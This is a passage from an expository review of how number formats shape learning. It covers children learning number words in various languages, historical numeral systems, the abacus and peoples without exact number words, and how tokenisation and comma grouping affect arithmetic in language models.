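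The models with spaces learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last, because the middle digits depend on more of the input. They still ended up with a usable carry, so the learning order is weak evidence about the final method. The activity at each space formed a ring, and the position on the ring corresponded to the carry, from 0 to 30. In one middle column, copying the activity from a problem with a carry of 5 into one with a carry of 10 changed the digit as predicted in 84% of cases. The researchers matched the problems by column total, so the copied activity might represent the column's final result rather than the carry alone.

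Satariyan and colleagues argue that large language models rely on heuristics because their training format had no separate place for the carry. That can't be the whole explanation, since Quirke's models learned to carry without spaces. Both groups also filled their training data with problems that have many carries, whereas language models learn from whatever sums appear in ordinary text. The data may therefore explain as much of the difference as the format does, at least for addition.

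## How number words affect children's learning

The closest human comparison to these experiments comes from children who learn the same numbers through different words. Children in Beijing, London and Berlin all write 24 with the same two digits, but they learn to say it before they write it, and the words differ. As with a model that trains on one set of sums in two formats, only the form of the numbers changes. But researchers can't assign children to languages at random, so the groups they compare also grow up in different homes and schools.

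### Two ways in which number words differ

Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025) review research on how number words affect children's learning in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*. Number words are base-transparent if they state the tens and units explicitly, as in the Mandarin for 42, sì shí èr ("four-ten-two"). They are order-congruent if they name the parts of a number in the order we write its digits. The table gives literal translations of the words for four numbers, but keeps the original word where a speaker would not hear any parts in it.

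| Language | 11 | 14 | 24 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | ten-one | ten-four | two-ten-four | nine-ten-seven |
| English | eleven | four-teen | twenty-four | ninety-seven |
| French | onze | quatorze | twenty-four | four-twenty-ten-seven |
| German | elf | four-ten | four-and-twenty | seven-and-ninety |

Mandarin number words name the tens and units in the order they are written, so a child who knows the words for 1 to 10 can build every number up to 99. The word for ten works like the place markers that Nogueira and colleagues put between digits. In English, "eleven" and "twelve" contain no recognizable word for ten, the words from 13 to 19 put the unit first, and "-teen" and "-ty" only faintly resemble "ten". German puts the unit before the tens all the way to 99, a pattern researchers call inversion. French keeps the written order but switches to counting in twenties, so 80 is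 "four-twenty".

### From a memorised list to a rule

Children start reciting number words at about age two, much as they recite the alphabet. At this stage, a child who can count to ten may still hand over a random number of toys when asked for one toy. Later, most children discover the rule that they can count on from each tens word by repeating it with "one" to "nine" in order.

Where children stop counting can show whether they have learned the rule for building number words. A child who had only memorised the words in order would be as likely to stop at 24 as at 29. In several studies, English-speaking children tended to stop at numbers like 29 or 39, and many could carry on when an adult supplied the next tens word. Those who carried on from 29 evidently knew how to build the numbers from 31 to 39 and lacked only the word "thirty".

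In *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?* (2020), Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues used this idea to compare languages. Children aged three and a half to six and a half counted as high as they could, up to 140. When they made a mistake, the experimenter told them the next number and let them continue. The table's last column gives the share of children who counted at least two more decades after a mistake, with no more than three further errors.

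| Language | Children | Average age | Average count before a mistake | Average count with help | Recovered after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese (Hong Kong) | 118 | 5.2 | 73 | 94 | 51% |
| English (United States) | 111 | 4.8 | 41 | 61 | 38% |
| Slovenian (Slovenia) | 99 | 5.2 | 27 | 44 | 26% |

Cantonese number words are as regular as Mandarin ones, and the Cantonese speakers counted furthest. But Schneider and colleagues rate Slovenian as more regular than English, and the Slovenian children did worst even though they were older than the Americans. This is probably because Slovenian children get little counting practice before they start school, and often can't count past ten before age five. So regular number words don't guarantee early counting, and some of the Cantonese speakers' lead may also come from practice.

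The same children answered questions about quantities. They saw, for example, 24 fish in a pond, and then a lily pad covered them. One more fish swam in, and the experimenter asked whether there were now 25 or 26. Cantonese speakers chose correctly 63% of the time and Slovenian speakers 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each language, the children who counted further or were better at naming the next number also did better on this task.

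Hindi and Gujarati have less regular number words. In Hindi, 2 is do, 5 is pānch and 10 is das, but 25 is pachchīs and 52 is bāvan. The words are so irregular that some linguists have argued that speakers have to memorise the first hundred. Children learning these two languages were worse at counting and at the fish questions than children learning the three more regular languages. But in almost every language, children with a better command of the counting rules did better on the fish questions, which suggests that irregular words slowed children's learning of the rules but did not prevent it.

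Counting aloud can't fully show whether a child knows a rule or has memorized the numbers, because the child may have heard any ordinary number before. Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?* by inventing number words. They told 86 English-speaking children aged three to six that "the Blicky language" goes "fifteen, sixteen, seventeen, eighteen, nineteen, blicky", and then asked what comes after "blicky-seven". The children answered 42.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 47.1% for English numbers. More than half of the children couldn't count to 20 without a mistake, so some children learn the rule well before they know the whole list.

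The question contains the pattern, though, which makes the test easier. A child can repeat "blicky" and replace "seven" with "eight". Children did much worse when asked only what comes after "blicky", which required them to supply the pattern themselves. They also did better on invented numbers that corresponded to numbers within their own counting range (58% correct) than on those beyond it (27%). A child who had fully grasped the rule would have less trouble with numbers beyond that range, so many of these children probably had a partial rule that worked best near familiar numbers.

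A child who can name the next number also may not understand that numbers never run out. For *Everything is Infinite*, Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 112 American children aged four to seven. About 81% agreed that they could add 1 to the biggest number they could think of, but only 60% said that numbers go on forever. Skill at naming the next number predicted the first belief but not the second.

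### Gaps that open where the words differ

In 1995, Miller and colleagues compared English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking children aged three to five. Göbel and colleagues report that the two groups counted equally well up to 10, but the Mandarin speakers did better between 10 and 20, especially above 12. The gap began where Mandarin number words become more regular than English ones. This position is stronger evidence for an effect of number words than the gap's size is, because more practice or better teaching would probably have helped the Mandarin speakers with the first ten numbers too.

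Number words may also affect how children think about quantities. In a 2020 experiment by Guerrero and colleagues, children saw objects in four sets of ten and had to give a certain number, such as 32. Korean speakers, whose word for 32 is "three-ten-two", began to give three sets of ten and two single objects at a younger age than English speakers, most of whom were still counting out single objects.

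Earlier studies found a similar difference when children built numbers from blocks. Japanese and Korean six-year-olds tended to use blocks of ten and single blocks, whereas American, French and Swedish children mostly used single blocks. However, Moeller, Zuber and colleagues (2015), in *Intransparent German number words complicate transcoding*, cite a later study in which English-speaking children who received suitable teaching understood tens and units about as well as the Asian children in the earlier work.

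The most careful comparison between countries found the smallest effect. *Transparent number-naming system gives only limited advantage for preschooler's numerical development* (Lê and Noël, 2020) tested 104 Vietnamese and 104 French-speaking Belgian children aged three and a half to five and a half. In Vietnamese, 11 is "ten-one" and 30 is "three-ten". The two groups were similar in age, reasoning ability and parents' education, and the study excluded children who took extra mathematics classes.

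On average, the Vietnamese children counted to 28 and the Belgian children to 20. The difference came mainly from the irregular French words for 11 to 16, since 31 Belgian children but only three Vietnamese children got stuck on those numbers. On the other seven tasks, which included counting objects, comparing numbers and adding, the Vietnamese children did no better.

Some of those tasks could hardly have shown an advantage, because the additions had answers of 10 or less, where the words are equally simple in both languages, and one task used no number words. But children also had to count sets of up to 17 objects and say which of two spoken numbers, such as 15 and 18, was larger. The Vietnamese children had no lead on these tasks either, so an easier list of words did not give them a better grasp of the quantities.

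Vietnamese parents also reported slightly more number activities at home, which may account for part of their children's lead in counting. Vietnamese, unlike French, does not mark the difference between singular and plural, which may explain why 89% of the Vietnamese children understood the meaning of "two", compared with 98% of the Belgian children. Comparing two languages therefore cannot isolate the effect of a single property of their number words.

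### Mistakes that follow the words

Errors in writing numbers are more informative because different number words predict different mistakes. Moeller and colleagues dictated 67 numbers of up to three digits to 20 German-speaking and 20 Japanese-speaking children in their first year of school. The average age in each group was about seven. The Japanese children attended a Japanese school in Germany and, according to the researchers, had not yet encountered German numbers. Both curricula covered numbers up to 20 by the end of the year, so much of the test went beyond what the children had learned.

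The German speakers made about five times as many errors as the Japanese children. Their most common error was a reversal, such as writing 52 after hearing "five-and-twenty", which the Japanese children almost never did. Better teaching in general might explain why the Japanese children made fewer errors overall, but not why they made almost none of this kind. Göbel and colleagues report that, in languages with inversion, reversals account for up to half of children's errors in writing numbers.

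German number words name the units before the tens, which causes trouble for children taking dictation because they have to write the tens first. Writing numbers in reverse helped transformers handle carries when learning addition, but dictation involves no carries.

French number words lead to different errors. On hearing quatre-vingt-dix-sept (97), some French children write 4217, 42017 or 8017 because they try to write the parts of the word one after another. French speakers in Belgium say nonante, a regular word for 90, and Moeller and colleagues cite a study in which Belgian children made fewer mistakes than French children with numbers in the 70s and 90s. This comparison isolates the effect of number words unusually well, because the two groups speak almost the same language and the difference appeared at the numbers whose names differ. Another study found that English-speaking children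 wrote and read numbers better than French-speaking children, but only above 70.

Some effects of inversion last into adulthood. In *Multiple number-naming associations*, Xenidou-Dervou, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) asked Dutch adults who also spoke English whether a number they heard matched two digits they saw at the same time. Dutch has the same inversion as German, so 49 is "nine-and-forty". The researchers also tested made-up regular names, such as "forty-and-nine". The adults were faster with the usual Dutch names but more accurate with the made-up ones. Some may have drawn on their knowledge of English, and the pattern partly depended on how well they spoke it.

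### Separating the words from the schooling

Children in East Asia also do better than Western children in mathematics generally, and regular number words are one proposed reason. But these children often spend more time on mathematics at school and at home, and their teachers use different methods. A better test compares children who live in the same place but learn to count in different languages.

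Such a test is possible in Hong Kong, where some primary schools teach mathematics in Chinese and others teach the same curriculum in English. Mark and Dowker (2015), in *Linguistic influence on mathematical development is specific rather than pervasive*, compared children from one school of each kind, all of whom spoke Chinese at home, with children in Oxford. The children were about seven or nine years old, and the final sample had 16 to 27 children in each group. They took a general test of number skills, which included reading numbers and written sums. They also read pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 51 and 47, and pointed to the larger number in each.

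| Group | Number skills at about 7 | Errors comparing numbers at about 7 | Number skills at about 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, taught in Chinese | 18.1 | 0.3 | 26.9 |
| Hong Kong, taught in English | 17.0 | 1.4 | 23.6 |
| Oxford, taught in English | 9.2 | 3.1 | 16.3 |

At seven, the Chinese-taught children compared two-digit numbers more accurately than both other groups, which fits the idea that regular number words help children understand tens and units. By nine, the three groups no longer differed reliably on this task.

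On the test of number skills, by contrast, the two Hong Kong groups were only about one point apart at age seven, and both were about eight points or more ahead of the Oxford group. The order of the three groups stayed the same after Mark and Dowker adjusted for scores on a reasoning test. Children in Hong Kong therefore had most of the advantage over Oxford whichever language their school used. They may have benefited from counting in Chinese at home, but they also shared a school system and a culture that differ from Oxford's.

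On written arithmetic alone, the two Hong Kong groups scored about the same at age seven, but the Chinese-taught children were ahead at nine. If regular number words gave children an early advantage that faded, as the number comparisons suggest, the gap in arithmetic should have appeared earlier. It may reflect differences between the two schools or the difficulty of learning mathematics in a second language. Because the study included only one Hong Kong school of each kind, it can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of number words.

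The counting results were mixed. Among the younger children, those in Oxford counted from 1 to 30 better than those in Hong Kong. The Chinese-taught children seemed to do best at counting backwards, where a memorised sequence helps less, but the groups were too small for Mark and Dowker to compare them in pairs.

Wales provides a similar test. Welsh number words are regular, and about a fifth of children in Wales attend schools that teach in Welsh, under the same national curriculum as English-language schools. *English and Chinese Children's Performance on Numerical Tasks* (Dowker and Li, 2019) describes a study in which the children at Welsh-language schools were better at reading and comparing two-digit numbers, so the effect again appeared on tasks that depend directly on tens and units. Overall arithmetic was about the same in both groups.

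Dowker and Li compared 35 seven-year-olds in Oxford with 40 in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong children were better at arithmetic. They were also faster, but not reliably more accurate, at comparing two-digit numbers and at placing numbers on a line. The researchers had expected the biggest gaps on pairs such as 32 and 29, where the larger number has the smaller units digit, and on number lines that went beyond 10. But the Hong Kong children were ahead by about as much on easy pairs and on the line from 1 to 10, where Chinese number words offer no particular help, so their speed advantage probably had other causes.

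The evidence suggests that opaque number words delay children's learning of the numbers above ten and lead to specific mistakes, such as reversals, but do not prevent children from learning the system. American children in Miller and colleagues' study took about a year longer than Chinese children to learn to count to 40. Similarly, the even number bases in Gomezjurado's experiments affected only how difficult learning was.

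Nobody knows exactly how long the delay lasts or how much of it comes from the words alone. *The Structure Beneath the Symbols*, a research review, notes that few studies have systematically traced how children's understanding of place value develops. Göbel and colleagues add that comparing natural languages can't show whether children benefit from hearing the word for ten or just from having fewer exceptions to learn, because regular languages usually have both features. Experiments with artificial number words could vary the two separately.

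### Teaching with more regular words

If opaque words cause the delay, replacing them in lessons should shorten it. For English, teachers have proposed saying "one-ty one" and "one-ty two" for 11 and 12, and "two-ty" and "three-ty" for 20 and 30. Another proposal is to keep the ordinary words but teach the numbers from 10 to 20 later, so that children learn the regular pattern from 20 onwards before its exceptions.

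A few researchers have taught children regular number words in class. In a 2016 study by Magargee and Beauford, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking children learned to count before kindergarten with names such as "one-ten one" for 11, and later did significantly better in mathematics. Such trials are better evidence about the effect of the words than comparisons between countries, because the children live in the same place and speak the same languages. But Göbel and colleagues consider the results promising rather than conclusive, and call for larger and longer experiments. Children in these trials also have to learn the ordinary words eventually, so a full test would have to account for any difficulty in switching. Lee and colleagues saw a similar difficulty when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on reversed answers.

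Norwegians used to say numbers above 20 in the German order, with the units first. When telephone numbers grew from five digits to six, the Telegraph Agency noticed that people made fewer errors if they said the digits in the order they wrote them. In 1951 Norway officially switched to that order.

Many people, especially older ones, kept the old number words after the reform, and both systems are still in use. This makes the reform a weaker test than it could have been, given that the country, the language and the numerals all stayed the same. Göbel and colleagues conclude that it is hard to measure how the change affected later generations. The clearest recorded benefit is therefore fewer mistakes with telephone numbers, which was the reform's original aim.

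## Written numerals, counting tools and people without number words

Societies have written numbers in different ways, and a few have no exact number words. Comparing these societies helps show which parts of arithmetic depend on a notation and which parts people can manage without one.

### What a numeral shows and what the reader remembers

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, sorted written numeral systems by how much of a number's meaning a reader can see on the page. Each digit in 447 conveys an amount (4, 4 or 7) and a power of ten. The reader can see the power from the digit's position, but has to remember the amount its shape stands for, because the shape 4 doesn't look like four of anything. Other systems differ in which parts of the meaning the reader can see and which the reader has to remember.

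| System | How it writes 447 | Visible on the page | Held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 447 | The power of ten | The amount each digit stands for |
| Egyptian | Four signs for a hundred, four for ten, seven for one | The amount, by counting signs | The power each sign stands for |
| Chinese | Separate signs for 4, hundred, 4, ten and 7 | Which sign gives the amount and which the power | What each sign means |
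| Greek | υμζ, with one letter each for 400, 40 and 7 | Neither | Both |

Zhang and Norman then broke the multiplication of two such parts into five steps. For 300 × 40 these are:

1. Find the power of ten in each number, 2 for 300 and 1 for 40.
2. Add the powers to get 3.
3. Find the amounts, 3 and 4.
4. Multiply the amounts to get 12.
5. Attach the power, giving 12 followed by three zeros, or 12,000.

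In Western numerals, steps 1, 2 and 5 depend only on position, so the reader can see them on the page. In Greek numerals, 300 is the letter τ and 40 is μ, and no part of τ stands for 3 or for a hundred, so the reader must do all five steps mentally. Zhang and Norman therefore consider Western numerals more efficient for multiplication. They inferred this from the steps of the method and did not time people using it. Users of both systems must still remember that 3 × 4 is 12.

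The base matters too, because a larger base requires larger addition and multiplication tables, which are harder to memorise. Babylonian scribes used base 60, in which 447 is 7 × 60 + 27, but they built all 59 digits from a sign for one and a sign for ten, so a reader could see that 27 contained two tens and seven ones.

### A multiplication in Roman numerals

Zhang and Norman start from the common view that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. Schlimm and Neth (2008) questioned this view in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* by modelling the individual steps of addition and multiplication with Arabic and Roman numerals.

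To multiply 23 by 16 in Western numerals, we start with 6 × 3 = 18, so we write 8 and carry 1. Then 6 × 2 = 12, plus the carry, makes 13, so the first line is 138. The second line is 230, and the two lines add up to 368. This takes four products, one carry and a short addition.

In Roman numerals the problem is XXIII × XVI. We multiply every symbol of XXIII by every symbol of XVI.

| Multiply XXIII by | Result |
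|---|---|
| X | CCXXX |
| V | LLVVV |
| I | XXIII |

Collecting the symbols gives CC, LL, XXXXX, VVV and III. We then exchange two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L and two Ls for a C, which leaves CCCLXVIII, or 368. This takes 15 products instead of four, but most of them repeat the same few facts, such as X × V = L.

The Roman method also requires less memorisation. Column multiplication uses 36 products of the digits from 2 to 9 and 45 sums of the digits from 1 to 9. The Roman symbols from V to M have at most 21 products, and six exchange rules replace the sums. Göbel and colleagues also describe Roman numerals as needing fewer facts but usually more operations. Schlimm and Neth conclude that the two systems are computationally similar, a conclusion many researchers dispute.

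These comparisons describe how a perfect user would calculate. Göbel and colleagues know of no experiments on how such properties affect real users, and no direct evidence survives of how people calculated with Roman numerals. Researchers can instead invent numerals and teach them to people.

### Learning invented numerals

In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) taught 204 adults one of two base-3 systems with three new symbols. Half learned a place-value system, like Western numerals. The other half learned a sign-value system, in which each symbol always has the same value, as in Roman numerals. The table shows both systems, with letters in place of the invented symbols.

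| Number | Place-value | Sign-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 5 | AB | BAA |
| 12 | CC | CB |
| 13 | AAA | CBA |
| 24 | BAC | CCBB |

Without being told the rules, the participants watched the numerals for 1 to 12 appear in order, half a second each, 60 times. They then saw pairs of numerals and chose the larger one in each. Half of the pairs came from the 12 numerals they had watched, and half from the next 12, which were new to them. Finally, they put the original 12 in order. Weiers and colleagues later gave another 102 people the same training with numerals in a random order, so that there was no system to learn.

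| Group (102 people each) | Comparing familiar numerals | Comparing new numerals | Familiar numerals placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-value | 81% | 76% | 65% |
| Sign-value | 89% | 85% | 70% |
| Random order | 53% | 53% | 12% |

The people who learned a real system applied what they had learned to new numerals. Weiers and colleagues conclude that they inferred the system's structure, and that sign-value systems may be easier to learn. The researchers also checked whether participants used shortcuts. Participants did not simply pick the longer numeral, since the place-value group got 77% of equal-length pairs right. They also did not look only at the leftmost symbol, since the same group was about as accurate when the leftmost symbols matched.

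However, participants could have solved every comparison between new numerals with another shortcut. In both systems, the numerals from 13 to 24 are in dictionary order, so anyone who knows the order of A, B and C can sort them like words, without knowing that the first symbol of BAC gives the number of nines. The comparison task therefore can't show whether participants understood place value. Asking them which number BAC stands for, or having them add two numerals, would have tested that.

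Computing students have trouble with these questions. Göbel and colleagues describe a study in which Herman and colleagues interviewed 26 undergraduates and tested 700 more on numerals in base 2 and base 16. In base 16, the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15, so 2A means 2 × 16 + 10 = 42. About 15% of the students consistently answered as though the 2 were worth two tens. About 25% answered as though a numeral in a larger base always stood for a larger number. One interviewed student read the B in 2B as 11 × 16 instead of 11.

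Göbel and colleagues suggest two reasons why these students did worse than the adults who learned invented numerals. The students had to convert between bases, add and subtract, which demands more than choosing the larger of two numerals. They also had to use familiar digits in a new way, which meant suppressing what they knew about base 10. Most of the students made neither mistake, so the difference between the two groups is smaller than it may seem.

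The first reason has some independent support. *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (2022) describes a tiny network that learned only to compare the numbers from 1 to 9, and could then compare longer, negative and decimal numbers. The network learned the boundary where two numbers are equal, without learning to add or convert anything. Nobody seems to have tested the second reason directly, which researchers could do by giving people the same conversions in familiar and invented digits.

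### Exact quantities without number words

The Pirahã, an indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon, have only three words for quantities. In *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, Frank (2012) reviews experiments with them and argues that none of the three words has an exact meaning. When Frank and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers growing sets of objects, the speakers used hói only for one object. When the sets shrank from ten, they used it for as many as six, so it may mean something like "few".

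People without exact number words can still estimate quantities. Infants and many animals share this ability, which researchers call the approximate number system. Its errors grow in proportion to the quantity, so a person who is typically off by one when estimating 10 objects would be off by about two when estimating 20. Researchers can therefore recognise estimation from this pattern of errors.

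Most experiments ask people to lay out as many objects as they have seen. In the easiest version, participants can place one object next to each object in a line. In harder versions, the original objects disappear before participants respond.

| Participants | Pairing objects one by one | Matching a quantity they can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Five Pirahã speakers (Gordon, 2004) | Errors | Errors typical of estimation |
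| 14 Pirahã speakers (Frank and colleagues, 2008) | Errors by only one person | Errors typical of estimation |
| Pirahã speakers in another village (Everett and Madora, 2012) | Systematic errors | Errors typical of estimation |
| Nicaraguan signers who could not count | Success | Much less accurate than signers who could |
| English speakers repeating a recording | Few errors | Errors typical of estimation |

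The results agree for hard matching but not for pairing, and that disagreement is unresolved. Frank and colleagues first used small sets to show their participants what a correct answer looked like. Everett and Madora point out that these participants lived in a village where Madora had earlier taught invented number words. Frank replies that his participants showed no knowledge of those words, though the lessons might still have helped them understand the task.

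The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, use number words consistently only up to about three. In one experiment they watched objects go into a container and some come out, then had to give the number left. The answer was always 0, 1 or 2, but they made errors typical of estimation, while French participants were nearly perfect. The Mundurukú therefore failed because they had trouble keeping track of the larger starting quantity, not because they lacked a word for the answer.

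Researchers disagree about what number words contribute. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build the concept of exact numbers by learning the list of number words and noticing that each word means one more than the last. Gelman and Gallistel proposed in 1978 that people are born with the concept, and that words only help them name and count quantities. Frank argues that number words are a tool for storing exact quantities in the moment.

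The best evidence that people can understand exact quantity without learning to count comes from deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared sign language and developed their own gestures. They could not produce a reliable count list. Researchers told them how many objects were in a box, then either changed the number or rearranged the objects. They almost always kept the same number gesture when the quantity stayed the same, and always changed it when the quantity changed. They understood that a set has an exact size even when they could not work out what that size was.

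The results from English speakers are the best evidence for Frank's view. They had known number words all their lives, but repeating the words of a recording kept them from using number words during the task, and they estimated on the hardest matches. Similar tests that occupied their spatial memory did not have this effect. This supports the idea that words help people keep track of a quantity, but it does not settle how children acquire the concept.

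The Tsimane' of Bolivia have regular number words that go well past 40, but some adults can count only to about 20, which allows a comparison within one language. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Pitt and colleagues in which both these adults and those who could count higher did fairly well on simple matching. On harder tasks, the people who could count only to about 20 switched from exact matching to estimation at around their own highest number. This fits the idea that counting words help people keep track, but people who can count higher may also have had more schooling.

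Da Silva Sinha and colleagues tested 12 speakers of Awetý, a Brazilian language with exactly 20 number words. The word for 5 means roughly "hand together is complete" and the word for 20 means "our feet are complete", and speakers look at their hands and feet as they count. The Awetý speakers matched visible sets of up to 20 blocks with 95% to 97% accuracy, compared with 98% to 99% for Portuguese speakers. After hearing a series of knocks in random order, they matched the number 88% of the time, compared with 93% for Portuguese speakers. The groups were too small to show whether these differences are real. The study did not test numbers above 20, where accuracy should fall based on the Tsimane' result.

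People can acquire exact numbers without number words. Butterworth and colleagues found that Indigenous Australian children with little formal mathematics teaching could learn to understand exact quantities. Schooling, language and everyday need for counting usually occur together, so small field studies can rarely separate their effects.

### Counting on the body and on an abacus

A counting system that works well for recording numbers can be poor for adding them. Frank describes the Oksapmin of Papua New Guinea, who count up to 27 by naming body parts from one hand, over the head and down to the other hand. In a 1982 study by Saxe, people who had little experience with money made systematic mistakes with sums such as 8 + 6. They could count off the first 8 body parts, but then had no way to keep track of the 6 as they counted on. People who used money more often had invented a method that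 split the body in two and used the second arm to count the 6, which meant learning to start the count from either side.

The abacus solves the same problem with beads. On a Japanese abacus, each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. When a user adds 6 to 8, the total of 14 does not fit in the units column, so they add one bead to the tens column and take 4 away from the units. The beads store the carry and the running total, so the user only has to remember the rules for moving them. Users of the mental abacus imagine moving the beads, so they do not need the object but must hold the picture in memory.

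Children who train with an abacus often calculate better than other children. In *Abacus Training Modulates the Neural Correlates of Exact and Approximate Calculations*, abacus-trained Chinese children were more accurate than untrained children at exact addition but not at approximate addition. This is consistent with the abacus representing exact digits. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review, also reports benefits for memory and general intelligence. But children who choose abacus lessons may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can't show what the training caused.

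*Protocol for a systematic review* describes better evidence from a randomised trial by Barner and colleagues (2016) at a school in India for children from poor families. The researchers assigned children aged five to seven to lessons with a physical and mental abacus or to the standard mathematics curriculum, for three hours a week over three years. The abacus group did better at arithmetic, but their general cognitive abilities did not change significantly. The mental abacus therefore seems to give children a better way to calculate without improving their thinking in general.

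### Networks that learn human number systems

Researchers can also train networks on human number words, which removes the differences between homes and schools. In *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026) did this with 128 human number systems and several hundred artificial ones. A very small network read a numeral such as "two ten three" piece by piece and had to locate it on a line from 1 to 99. It saw small numbers far more often than large ones, as people do, with 1 and 2 making up about three-quarters of its training examples.

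When the test had the same mix of numbers as the training data, regular numeral systems were no easier to learn than irregular ones. When the test covered all the numbers from 1 to 99 equally, the networks did better with regular systems, probably because they could reuse the parts of common numerals in rare ones. Among artificial systems with hardly any pattern, regularity mattered less and shorter numerals were easier to learn.

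A study of transformers already trained on text found no such advantage. *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2020) tested the hypothesis that the models would do best on Japanese number words, which are the most regular, and worst on French ones, but the ranking of the languages changed from task to task. The models had seen different amounts of text in each language, which may have hidden any effect of the number words.

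In *Last Words* (2026), Li and Sproat avoided this problem by inventing six number systems, including one in the German order and one modelled on Igbo, a Nigerian language in which 2,000 is "thousand two". They gave two Claude models a few dozen examples of each system and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly, and it got almost no names completely right when it had to write a program to produce them. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the systems. Its few errors in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' rules, and Li and Sproat conclude that it solved the task perfectly.

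### What carries over from people to models

For both people and models, a larger base makes written numbers shorter but requires memorizing more digit combinations. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that models needed more training data in larger bases for both addition and multiplication. For multiplication, this held even for models already trained on ordinary text. The models rarely got long products exactly right, so part of the evidence for multiplication is based on how close their answers came.

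Zhang and Norman's question about what a reader can see also applies to tokens. A multi-digit token is like a Greek letter numeral, because nothing in the token for 347 shows a 3, a 4 or a 7. A Babylonian digit covers a similarly wide range, but its reader can see the parts. The comparison doesn't hold for position. Unlike a person, who sees at once which column a digit is in, a model has to work it out.

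Regular number words also seem to help both children and neural networks, with the same limit. They helped Silvi and colleagues' networks only when the test included numbers that were rare in training, and they gave Vietnamese children no advantage in sums with answers up to 10. The similarity is suggestive, but the networks started with a built-in number line, while children have to learn how number words relate to quantities.

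The parallel between written steps and counting tools is only an analogy, because beads and paper just store a person's intermediate results, whereas a scratchpad also gives a model more computation. Similarly, a model that has to answer immediately, unlike a Pirahã speaker, has symbols for every number and lacks only the room to write out intermediate steps. People without number words fall back on estimation, an ability they share with other animals, but Pantsar (2019) points out in *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* that a computer could learn arithmetic without starting from that ability.

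Old habits can interfere with new number formats in both students and language models. Herman's students read base-16 numerals as though they were in base 10, and GPT-3 got worse at subtraction when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it to write answers in reverse. There is no evidence that these similar results have the same cause. The students knew the new rule and had to suppress an old one, while GPT-3 was fine-tuned only on examples, without any explanation.

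Instruction makes it unreliable to compare directly how fast people and models learn. In an earlier experiment with invented base-4 numerals, Krajcsi and Szabó explained the rules, and adults got more than 95% of comparisons right. A small transformer gets only examples and starts with no concept of number. Opus 4.8 also learned from a few dozen examples, but Li and Sproat point out that it had presumably read trillions of tokens in many languages, whereas many children learn to count from one language. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) adds that language models have memorised far more number systems than most people ever meet.

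People can also change the format themselves. Someone who finds LXXIII × XXVII awkward can rewrite it as 73 × 27, and the Oksapmin changed their body count when they needed to add money. A small transformer trained to answer in one format cannot do this, but a language model that can write out its reasoning or run code can convert a problem before solving it, which may remove its difficulty with the original format.

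## Diagnosing errors in deployed models

Users can often tell whether the input format caused a deployed language model's error, even though they can't change the model's tokeniser or training data. They can combine evidence from rewriting the question, letting the model write out its working, giving it a calculator, and studying its wrong answers.

### Commas that regroup the digits

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that adding commas to the numbers in a sum can make a model much more accurate. The paper tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokeniser cuts long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. A comma is always a separate token, so commas in the usual places make the chunks run from the right instead. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the numbers are cut into 830|208|0, 352|945|6 and 118|315|36 without commas, and into 8|302|080, 3|529|456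 and 11|831|536 with them, leaving out the comma tokens.

| Format | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| With commas | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

When numbers are written without commas, the chunks of digits in the answer don't line up with those in the question. For example, the question may contain the chunk 830, which counts ten-thousands, while the answer contains 118, which counts hundred-thousands. With commas, the chunks line up from the right. Singh and Strouse gave the models 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each after eight worked examples. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

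Commas might also help because they add tokens, which gives the model more passes, or because they are common in ordinary text. To rule out these explanations, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, and GPT-3.5 did about as well. They then put separators between chunks cut from the left, which adds the same number of tokens without regrouping the digits. This didn't help and often reduced accuracy, so the gain came from the grouping.

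The wrong answers also suggested that the chunks were causing the errors. GPT-3.5 got 94% of plain sums right when the answer was as long as one of the numbers in the question, but only 8% when it was longer than both, as in the example. In those longer answers, it nearly always wrote the first three digits correctly but got the fourth, which starts the second chunk, wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

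GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples showed it how to repeat the question with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. Writing only the answer with commas helped less. The gap between the formats was smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but larger again in the later GPT-4 Turbo.

Commas don't help every newer model. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave models 336 calculations in plain digits and in six regional formats. For some models, separating groups of three digits with commas matched or beat plain digits, while less familiar conventions such as 922.436,38 usually did worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly with all six formats. It reads one digit at a time, so commas can't improve how it groups digits and only add symbols between them. Reddy and colleagues doubt that this fully explains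 its low scores.

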